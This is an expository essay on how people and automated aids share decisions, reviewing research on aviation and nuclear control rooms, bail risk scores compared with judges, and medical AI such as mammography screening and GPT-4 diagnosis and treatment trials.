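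The autopilot both chose the movement and carried it out, so the experiment can't show which caused the damage. An earlier study suggests that carrying it out may have been the cause. Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), had 30 people do a simulated control task in which people and machines shared the work in various ways and the automation sometimes failed. Participants had a lower workload and higher situation awareness when the machine selected the option, but they recovered worse from failures when the machine had been implementing the actions. This is hard to reconcile with the risk rising at action selection, and suggests that it rises at implementation instead. Generating options jointly with the machine was also worse than leaving that job to either the person or the machine, so keeping people involved does not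 always help.

An air traffic control study by Fitri Trapsilawati, which Wickens presents, raises another doubt about the explanation. In it, 48 people with air traffic experience used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart, which they could accept or reject. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft too close to a third one. Half the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft from the side, so they could see altitudes directly.

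Performance dropped sharply at this first failure, but much less for people with the side view. They also answered more questions about the airspace correctly, such as how high one aircraft was relative to another. The aid chose the manoeuvres for both groups, so giving up that choice can't fully explain why people miss a failure. Being able to see the data behind the advice also mattered. Wickens hopes such displays can keep the benefit of a recommendation while reducing its danger. He acknowledges that the study didn't test the failure of an aid that only describes the situation, so it can't show whether the side view makes recommendations as safe as descriptions.

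### The nuclear control-room dispute

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged the lumberjack effect most directly, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They objected that one can infer little about complex work from evidence on simple tasks, and tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. In some scenarios a valve failed to close.

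The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, although the lumberjack model predicts a fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues agreed that the meta-analysis had lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, but denied that this study was a proper test of the lumberjack effect. They objected mainly that the plant had failed while the aid kept working. An aid that runs a procedure correctly may give the crew more time to notice a stuck valve, so there is no reason to expect more automation to hurt performance in that situation. A proper test would have required the aid to disappear, recommend a wrong step or fail to report a critical fault. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could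 not compare gains in normal operation with losses after a failure.

Another objection in the reply was to the study's measure of awareness, a questionnaire asking operators how important different plant readings were at a given moment. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Also, only eight crews served in each condition, which may be too few to detect a difference in performance. The small sample could explain why an expected effect was missing, but the objection to the questionnaire matters more for the finding that awareness rose when the theory predicted it would fall.

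The operators' opinions fitted the lumberjack effect better than their performance did. As automation increased, their answers to questions about problems such as feeling out of the loop moved in the direction the model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because measured performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight because the questions most closely matched the issue in dispute. The ratings are a reason to run a better test, but crews could feel out of the loop and still perform well.

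In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning accused their critics of misrepresenting the study, responded to each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion. They have since argued that no measure of situation awareness has been validated well enough for use in process control. That is a fair reply to critics who demand a validated questionnaire, but it also weakens Jamieson and Skraaning's own finding that awareness increased.

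The exchange reflects a disagreement about method. In a 2018 commentary on David Kaber's article about frameworks for levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning wrote that they try to help designers mainly by building prototypes and testing them in realistic work, rather than through models whose predictive value they doubt. The two positions are closer than they sound. The nuclear study is good evidence that highly automated procedures need not stop trained crews from handling a fault in the plant, but it is poor evidence about what the same crews would do if the procedures themselves were wrong.

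### What counts as a failure of automation

Skraaning and Jamieson later argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly when they count only failures of the support system itself. Cooke agrees in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*. In several aviation accidents, the automation worked as designed but received inaccurate data from another part of the aircraft. One of her examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, where a sensor failed and Boeing had not drawn attention to the new automation that depended on it.

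This broader definition would cover an aid that receives false readings from a faulty sensor. It does not obviously cover a valve that sticks while the aid works correctly, so it answers only part of the objection to the nuclear study. It does show why testing an aid on its own is not enough. A program can apply its rules perfectly and still recommend the wrong action because it received wrong information, and an operator who sees only the recommendation has little chance of noticing the error.

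Later work has not settled the dispute. Tao (2021) tested procedures for nuclear emergencies and found that a high level of automation improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload, but lowered their situation awareness. This matches the lumberjack prediction and contradicts the earlier nuclear result on awareness. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) examines workload and trust, but neither measures whether a crew can recover from a wrong recommendation.

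People may also respond differently to a failure if they believe the machine is intelligent. Cooke describes an experiment in which teams of three used a simulated remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets. One member, secretly working with the researchers, played an AI teammate. When a display stopped showing location information, the other two worked around the problem by telling each other what they knew. When the supposed AI misunderstood them, they could succeed only by repeating their request until it complied, and many teams moved on without the photograph. Some participants assumed the mistake was theirs, because they were new to the task and thought the AI should know better.

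## Bail hearings: where a statistical score beats the judge, and what it leaves out

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for his trial. She may release him on a promise to return, or demand cash bail, a deposit he must pay before he can leave. Much of the decision is predicting whether he would miss his court date or commit a crime if released. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* describes bail judges as mostly untrained for this work. They decide on the spot, with limited information and little or no contact with the defendant.

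The cockpit and control-room experiments were based on the assumption that a person should be able to take over from the machine. Bail is a good place to test whether letting a person take over improves decisions, because courts make millions of bail decisions and keep records of what released defendants do next.

### Formulas against experts

In the 1920s, researchers were already comparing formulas with experts at predicting which prisoners would succeed on parole. The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the few studies then available in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Grove and Lloyd explain in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction* that his crucial distinction was between ways of gathering data and ways of combining them. It may take an interviewer to notice that a prisoner seems hostile, but a formula can still combine her rating of his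 hostility with his age and record. In the terms used for the other cases, Meehl left information to people and asked whether a person or a formula should do the analysis.

Meehl concluded that formulas usually did at least as well as experts, and later studies supported this. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a 1996 preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that at most 5% of 136 studies favoured the experts. Many comparisons were therefore close to a tie, but even then the formula is usually much cheaper than the expert.

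A small example shows why experts find it hard to beat a formula. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records, and 70 of them will complete parole successfully. A formula that predicts success for all 100 is wrong 30 times. A parole officer who knows that about 30 will fail tries to pick them out, but with identical records she can do no better than chance. Of the 30 she picks, 21 would have succeeded, and 21 of the 70 she passes will fail, so she is wrong 42 times. To beat the formula, she has to be right about more than half of the people she picks, which requires information that is not in the records.

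Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, uses statistical decision theory to explain Meehl's result that statistical rules usually predict at least as well as experts. The result holds only when there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and predictions are judged on average performance alone. Bail fits these conditions quite well, since a defendant either returns to court or does not, and his criminal record is already in a database. But a judge also owes each defendant a decision on his own case, and average performance does not measure whether he received it.

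### The broken leg

Meehl gave an exception that people still cite. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because it leaves out that decisive fact.

The exception applies less often than it seems to. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the professor will go. A new fact makes staying at home the better prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on evenings when he stays in as on evenings when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets this condition. A sore throat that is three times as common on evenings at home reduces the odds to 9 to 3, so he still has a 75% chance of going, and someone who predicts that he will stay in because of it will usually be wrong.

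A judge might learn at the hearing that a defendant has a plane ticket for tomorrow, or that he missed his last court date because he was in hospital. Either fact could justify departing from a score based on his record. She may also notice that he is slouching or won't look at her, but it is much less clear that this predicts anything. Letting judges override a score therefore helps only if they can tell which information justifies doing so.

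### When experience deserves trust

Judges might learn to tell the difference through long practice. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) examines when that happens. Daniel Kahneman, known for research on errors in intuitive judgement, wrote it with Gary Klein, known for studies of experts whose intuitions work well. They agreed that the quality of intuitive judgement depends on whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that this learning requires immediate and accurate feedback.

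Bail judges get little feedback on their decisions. A released defendant may miss court weeks later, possibly in front of another judge. A jailed defendant has no opportunity to miss court, so the judge never learns whether he would have come back. A judge who is too strict could work for twenty years without seeing evidence of a single unnecessary detention. Collins, in *Expertise*, says that judges making parole decisions don't get rapid feedback either.

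An experiment suggests that the missing feedback matters. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had earlier found that ordinary people predicted reoffending as accurately as statistical algorithms. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. But the original participants had learned after each answer whether they were right. When Lin and colleagues removed this feedback, as in a courtroom, the algorithms' lead became particularly large. Algorithms also beat people in the three other datasets they examined, and when both had more facts about each defendant. However, the participants were not judges, and they read descriptions of defendants instead of meeting them.

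### The New York simulations

The best-known comparison with real judges is by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They used records of several hundred thousand defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there are supposed to base release on whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, so the team trained a machine-learning model to predict this from facts such as the current charge and past record. (In the study's headline results, "crime" is a loose term that includes missing a court date.)

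Researchers can check the model's predictions only for defendants the judge released, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Jailed defendants may differ from released defendants with the same record. For example, a judge might jail a man because he threatened a witness in the courtroom, and a model trained only on released defendants would underestimate the risk of people like him.

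Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with it partly by using differences between judges. The courts assigned cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The comparison works as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Lenient judges see 100 defendants and release 90, of whom 15 miss court.
2. Stricter judges see 100 similar defendants and release 80, of whom 12 miss court.
3. The algorithm starts with the 90 people the lenient judges released and picks the 10 it considers riskiest to jail as well.
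4. If 7 of those 10 are among the 15 who missed court, 8 failures remain, against 12 for the stricter judges at the same release rate.

Every person the algorithm chooses to jail in step 3 was released, so researchers know his outcome. The method cannot test the opposite choice, releasing someone whom even the lenient judges jailed. Researchers have to estimate how that person would have behaved, based on released people who resemble him on paper.

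In a simulation, using the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without raising crime. These are upper estimates, and they don't come from a court that adopted the algorithm. Even so, a much smaller gain would matter to many defendants. The comparison between strict and lenient judges also makes it hard to attribute the whole gap between the algorithm and the judges to things the judges saw in the courtroom.

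### Aims missing from the target

Kleinberg and colleagues warned that judges may have aims the algorithm ignores. A judge might release a mother with a 30% risk of missing court and jail a childless man with a 25% risk because she also cares about the mother's children. An algorithm that reversed those decisions would reduce the expected number of missed court dates, but it might still be worse by the judge's standards.

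The team tested some of these aims, such as reducing violent crime or racial inequity, which judges might care about most. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the same gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection for any aim that appears in the data, but researchers can't run the same check on a judge's concern for a defendant's children if the court kept no record of them.

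The economist Ashesh Rambachan used a more forgiving test of whether a judge's choices could be consistent with accurate predictions under a wide range of preferences about jail and misconduct. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*, he estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges still made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a lower bound because a judge with unusual enough preferences can predict badly and still pass the test. The estimate also implies that unmeasured aims can't explain all the errors.

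The score also leaves out the harm that jail does to the defendant. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* cites an estimate of about $30,000 in lost earnings and government benefits for each person detained. As with the decision to treat a patient, the threshold for jailing someone depends on the payoffs. If the $30,000 were the only cost of jail, detention would be justified above a 30% risk of missing court if preventing a missed date is worth $100,000, and above 50% if it is worth $60,000.

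Bail also suits a formula unusually well because its aims are narrow. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* contrasts it with sentencing, where judges have to balance aims that are hard to measure, such as retribution and mercy. A good forecast of reoffending settles less of a sentencing decision, so the New York results are weak support for letting an algorithm decide sentences.

### What judges do with the power to override

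Courts that adopt a score normally let judges override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, tests whether these overrides bring in useful knowledge or introduce mistakes, using bail decisions in a US city where judges could reject an algorithm's recommendation. The method separates a judge's skill at predicting misconduct from her leniency, so she does not count as a bad predictor merely for releasing more people.

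"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Random overrides do harm even though they are not biased against anyone. Suppose a judge jails a man with a 10% risk of misconduct and, to keep her release rate the same, frees one with a 40% risk. On average, each such swap adds 0.3 cases of misconduct. She may have believed at the time that she was acting on a decisive fact the algorithm had left out.

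The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made better use of relevant private information and overreacted less to striking events. Meehl's exception is therefore real, but most of the judges could not apply it well. In principle, a court that could identify the skilled judges would do better to let them override the score than to ban all overrides. Identifying them is difficult because a court can check how defendants behaved after an override released them, but not how those jailed by an override would have behaved if released.

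Judges may have overridden the formula in some cases for reasons other than preventing misconduct, such as keeping a defendant in his job. The study would count these overrides as errors even if the judge predicted the risk correctly. This seriously weakens the claim that 90% of the judges decided badly. It offers less support for the claim that judges override the formula because they see risks it misses.

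### The Dane County trial

None of this evidence comes from a randomized trial of showing judges a score, but researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a randomly selected half of hearings, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses a defendant's age and nine factors from his criminal history, but not race or gender, to score the risks that he will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime.

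A second formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or release on a signed promise. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that this formula includes the community's policies and values, the requirements of state law and the county's resources. The scores are analysis, but the recommendation also contains a judgement about how much risk to tolerate.

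*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The table compares the judges' decisions with the formula's recommendations, whether or not the judge saw them.

| Decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Release, against a recommendation of cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
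| Cash bail, against a recommendation of release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

These judges agreed with the recommendation only 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, so they were not simply following it. Seeing it did not make their decisions significantly more accurate either.

Randomisation let the researchers measure how the PSA changed the number of unnecessary bails, even though they could not know the total. Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 defendants, of whom the same unknown number would stay out of trouble if released. If 600 of these people go free without bail in one half and 580 in the other, judges imposed 20 more unnecessary bails in the second half, whatever the unknown number is. The researchers found that the PSA made almost no difference to the number of unnecessary bails.

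The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits for how it would have compared with the judges. These limits showed that following the PSA recommendation every time would have produced substantially more unnecessary bail than the judges did. This is not clear evidence against Meehl, because the formula was also stricter than the judges. In the hearings where judges did not see it, the formula recommended cash bail in 36.5% of cases, whereas the judges imposed it in 25.2%. A stricter rule will produce more unnecessary bail even if its predictions are just as good. But the formula should then also have missed fewer future offenders, and the data showed no clear difference there, so its predictions may have been poor as well. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by comparing the algorithm with judges at equal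 rates of release.

Whether the judge or the formula is preferable also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is considered to be. For new crimes, the judge is clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. Below that ratio, including when the two mistakes count equally, the data do not show which is better. In a 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues give the corresponding ratio as 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. No ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100, made the formula clearly preferable.

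The team also had Llama 3, an open-source language model from Meta, decide the same cases from the same facts. It was also harsher than the judges, imposing bail unnecessarily in more cases. The prompt told the model to impose bail if the risks were "too high" but gave no threshold, so the model had to choose one as well as predict the risks. This model, which is now old, was a poor substitute for the judge under those instructions, but the test didn't measure how well a language model could estimate the risk if a court set the threshold.

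### Why better predictions might not change outcomes

In their final report on the trial, Griffin and colleagues found that the PSA moved decisions modestly in the direction it recommended. For example, among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, release without cash bail fell from 58% to 45%. Yet 28% of defendants in the PSA group were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

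The report gives two likely explanations. One is that the PSA did not distinguish well between defendants in Dane County, where those scored as high risk for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those scored as low risk. The other is that cash bail rarely changed behaviour. The researchers estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, who would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to pay bail.

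If the second explanation is right, the judge needs to know how much bail would reduce a defendant's likelihood of misbehaving, but the PSA estimates only how likely he is to misbehave if released. Suppose one man has a 40% risk with or without bail, and another has a 20% risk that bail would cut to 5%. The first man gets the higher score, but only the second gives the judge a reason to impose bail. Even an experienced judge is unlikely to know how much bail reduces the risk, since she sees how each defendant behaves with bail or without it, but never both.

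The county began giving judges the PSA in every assessed case in January 2020, before these results were available, according to the research organisation MDRC (2023). The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) reports that New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, reduced their use of jail without harming public safety. Both places used a risk assessment, but they also introduced other reforms, such as sending people to treatment instead of jail, so the report can't show how much the score contributed. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider literature and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

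### When a recommendation shares the blame

Kentucky's courts unintentionally tested the step from analysis to recommendation that worried aviation researchers. Judges already saw each defendant's risk score, and from June 2011 they also received a recommendation of leniency if the score was below a cut-off. The prediction did not change. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

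A judge who already has the score learns little more about the defendant from being told that it falls below a cutoff. Albright suggests that the recommendation instead changed decisions by reducing the blame a judge would take for a mistake. If a man she released commits a serious crime, she can point to the official recommendation to release him.

Elections seem to make judges more cautious. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. Voters may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but probably never about a jailed one who would have caused no trouble.

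### Which parts to leave with the judge

The evidence favours using a formula to combine the recorded facts, rather than leaving this to the judge, provided that the court has tested the formula on its own defendants. A judge's experience is a weak reason to prefer her judgement, because she rarely finds out how her decisions turned out. Experience could count for more if courts told judges what happened to the people they released, but judges still wouldn't learn what the people they jailed would have done if released.

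Context gives the judge a better claim to the final decision, because a formula cannot account for a plane ticket that nobody entered into the database. Most judges' overrides did not improve on the algorithm, so a court could require the judge to name the fact that justifies each override and explain why the score does not already reflect it.

People must decide how to weigh unnecessary jail against preventable crime, but each judge need not decide this at each hearing. Judges left to themselves may apply different standards to different defendants. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read invented cases, some with a risk estimate attached. Adding the estimate reduced the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. A legislature or a panel of judges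 could set the threshold publicly in advance, much as the Red Book committee wanted regulators to choose their inference rules before they assessed a particular chemical.

People should also be accountable for bail decisions, because a jailed defendant needs people who can explain the decision and reverse it on appeal. If the judge followed a recommendation, the explanation includes the score threshold behind it, so the officials who chose that threshold should have to defend it too.

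## Medicine: AI that reads scans, proposes diagnoses and advises on treatment

Hospitals can check more of their predictions than bail courts can, because a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious lump was cancer, and a missed cancer will often cause symptoms later. Medical researchers also routinely run randomised trials, so medicine has some of the best evidence on what happens when a machine takes over part of a decision.

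When AI points out something on a scan, it mostly supplies information. Proposing a diagnosis is analysis, and choosing a treatment also needs judgement. The results do not show AI help becoming steadily riskier and less useful from scans to diagnosis to treatment, partly because of how researchers scored the trials.

### Finding cancers in mammograms

In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could identify the scans that need only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support, and later excluded 19 from the analysis.

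The software gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists still decided which women to recall for more tests.

The first four rows of the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last row comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

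| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. They recalled 83 more women, so they raised only 7 more false alarms.

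An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If using a single reader for most scans had led to more missed cancers, many of them should have appeared later as interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance that the AI group's interval cancer rate could be at most 20% higher than the other group's. It was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so even the upper end was within the limit.

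The confidence interval for that result includes the possibility of no change, so the result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, contrary to AusDoc's headline. An expert panel correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026).

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The difference is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never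 have caused any harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to needless treatment.

The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, and the number of lowest-grade ones did not increase. The European panel thinks that finding many small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But a harmless cancer could also be small and confined to the breast. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show which explanation is right.

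The software's role in MASAI went slightly beyond supplying information, because its score determined how much attention each scan received. Whoever set the cut-off between 9 and 10 had to weigh radiologists' time against the risk of a missed cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement, which keeps two radiologists and adds the software as a third reader. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, the radiologists did not see the AI's results, but a scan with a high enough score went to a consensus meeting even if neither of them had flagged it. This prevents the software from influencing the radiologists' first impressions, but it does not halve the reading work.

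### When the software misreads a scan

AI's influence on clinicians' first impressions can be a serious problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on clinicians who use AI, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

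| Radiologists' experience | With correct suggestions | With wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience protected radiologists to some extent, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez cautions that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that incorrect suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in a screening programme.

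Software can also mislead by failing to flag something. In another experiment Sánchez covers, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for the cancers the AI missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. They may have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that the scan was normal.

Software like this can still help overall, as it did in MASAI. Suppose it misses 10 of every 100 cancers. On the figures from the British experiment, readers would find about 3 fewer of those 10 than they would have alone. To come out ahead, they would need to find at least 4 more of the other 90. If the software missed 30 cancers, readers would find about 10 fewer of those and would have to make up for that among the other 70. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how often the software is wrong, even though it only points things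 out and leaves every decision to the radiologist.

### A diagnosis trial in which GPT-4 did better alone

Doctors diagnose by combining symptoms, examination findings and test results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot helps them do this. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. Half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models but now well out of date.

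For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders, who did not know which group each physician was in, gave points for every part, so the score measured reasoning as well as the final answer.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit remains possible. When the researchers had GPT-4 answer the cases by itself, its median score was 92%.

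The physicians might have scored much higher by copying GPT-4's answers, but the trial doesn't show why they failed to benefit from it. The researchers had refined their own prompt, whereas the physicians received no training in how to question the model. Some may have asked it for too little, and others may have rejected correct suggestions. Sánchez points out that the researchers tested none of these explanations. The result resembles the finding that most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, though this trial's researchers didn't measure overrides.

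Sánchez offers another hypothesis, about the effort of checking. A radiologist can look at a highlighted spot in a few seconds. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a busy doctor may either accept it without much thought or stick with her own answer. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) make the related argument that "decision support" is often the wrong name for medical AI, because it gives doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement.

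GPT-4's 92% is also weaker evidence for replacing doctors than it looks, because clinicians had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them up. The model did only the analysis. In a real consultation, someone has to notice that the patient is hiding her drinking or that her ankles are swollen. Goh and colleagues warned against using their result to justify diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

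More recent studies suggest that the benefit depends partly on how much the user already knows. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 68 students to work with or without a language model. Those with the model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model and none of those without it made the correct diagnosis.

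*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found something similar among qualified doctors. A model's list of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists. The benefit shrank markedly when the model's answers were biased. The people who gain most from a model's knowledge are probably also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

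Researchers have also begun to test models during consultations instead of on written summaries. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested an AI that listened to simulated appointments and made suggestions while the doctor was still asking questions. The study reported signs of overreliance and concluded that such a system's value may depend on how its suggestions fit into the doctor's reasoning as well as on the model's capability. Early suggestions could help a doctor ask a question she would have missed, but they could also stop her from looking for anything else.

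### A treatment trial in which GPT-4 helped

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and many of the same colleagues also report a trial on management decisions, meaning which tests and treatments to choose and how to follow them up. The trial had 92 physicians and five cases, and again gave a randomly chosen half of the physicians access to GPT-4. The physicians received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers when new facts arrived.

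Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%, an estimated difference of 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Those with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), explains that the marking scheme listed every answer the experts considered reasonable and nobody was expected to give them all, so these low scores do not mean the physicians failed.

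So GPT-4 barely helped with diagnosis and clearly helped with treatment, the reverse of what the simple view predicts. However, the two trials used different cases and scoring, and their confidence intervals overlap. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) suggests that the contrast could come from the tasks, the available information, the scoring or how physicians used the model. The treatment trial also included diagnostic questions, on which GPT-4's estimated benefit was 12.1 points, compared with 6.1 on management questions. Those intervals also overlap, but the estimates don't support the idea that GPT-4 helps more with treatment than with diagnosis.

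Neither trial tested what happens when GPT-4 fails, beyond whatever mistakes it happened to make, so the results are also compatible with the aviation finding that people cope worst with failures when a machine has been choosing actions for them. A model could improve the average treatment plan and still do more harm when it is wrong than a mistaken diagnostic aid would.

### What the marking scheme could measure

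Treatment decisions often have no single right answer, so for each case a panel of two generalists, two specialists and a member of the research team agreed on a list of answers and how many points each deserved.

The supplement to the treatment trial prints one case in full. A 72-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure is recovering from emergency gallbladder surgery when she has brief episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to stroke. Four days after the operation, she has an episode that lasts two hours. The physician must decide whether to recommend an anticoagulant, which lowers the risk of stroke but raises the risk of bleeding.

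That question carries 9 of the case's 23 points:

- 2 points for recommending the anticoagulant
- 2 points for mentioning the patient's preferences or tolerance of risk
- 2 points for mentioning a standard score for the risk of stroke
- up to 3 points for other factors, such as the risk of bleeding or the length of the episodes

Suppose a physician writes that she would ask the patient, and would hold off if the patient feared bleeding more than a stroke. She earns two points for considering the patient's preferences but may lose two if she then follows them. The scheme can measure whether a physician remembers that preferences matter, but not whether she finds out what they are or lets them change the plan.

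Remembering relevant factors is still worth measuring, since a doctor who forgets to consider bleeding may hurt a patient. But language models are well suited to listing such factors, and a longer list could gain points but not lose them, because the graders did not subtract any for wrong answers. When the researchers adjusted for the length of the answers, GPT-4's benefit fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. This may overcorrect, because a more complete answer has to be longer, but it suggests that part of the benefit came from writing more.

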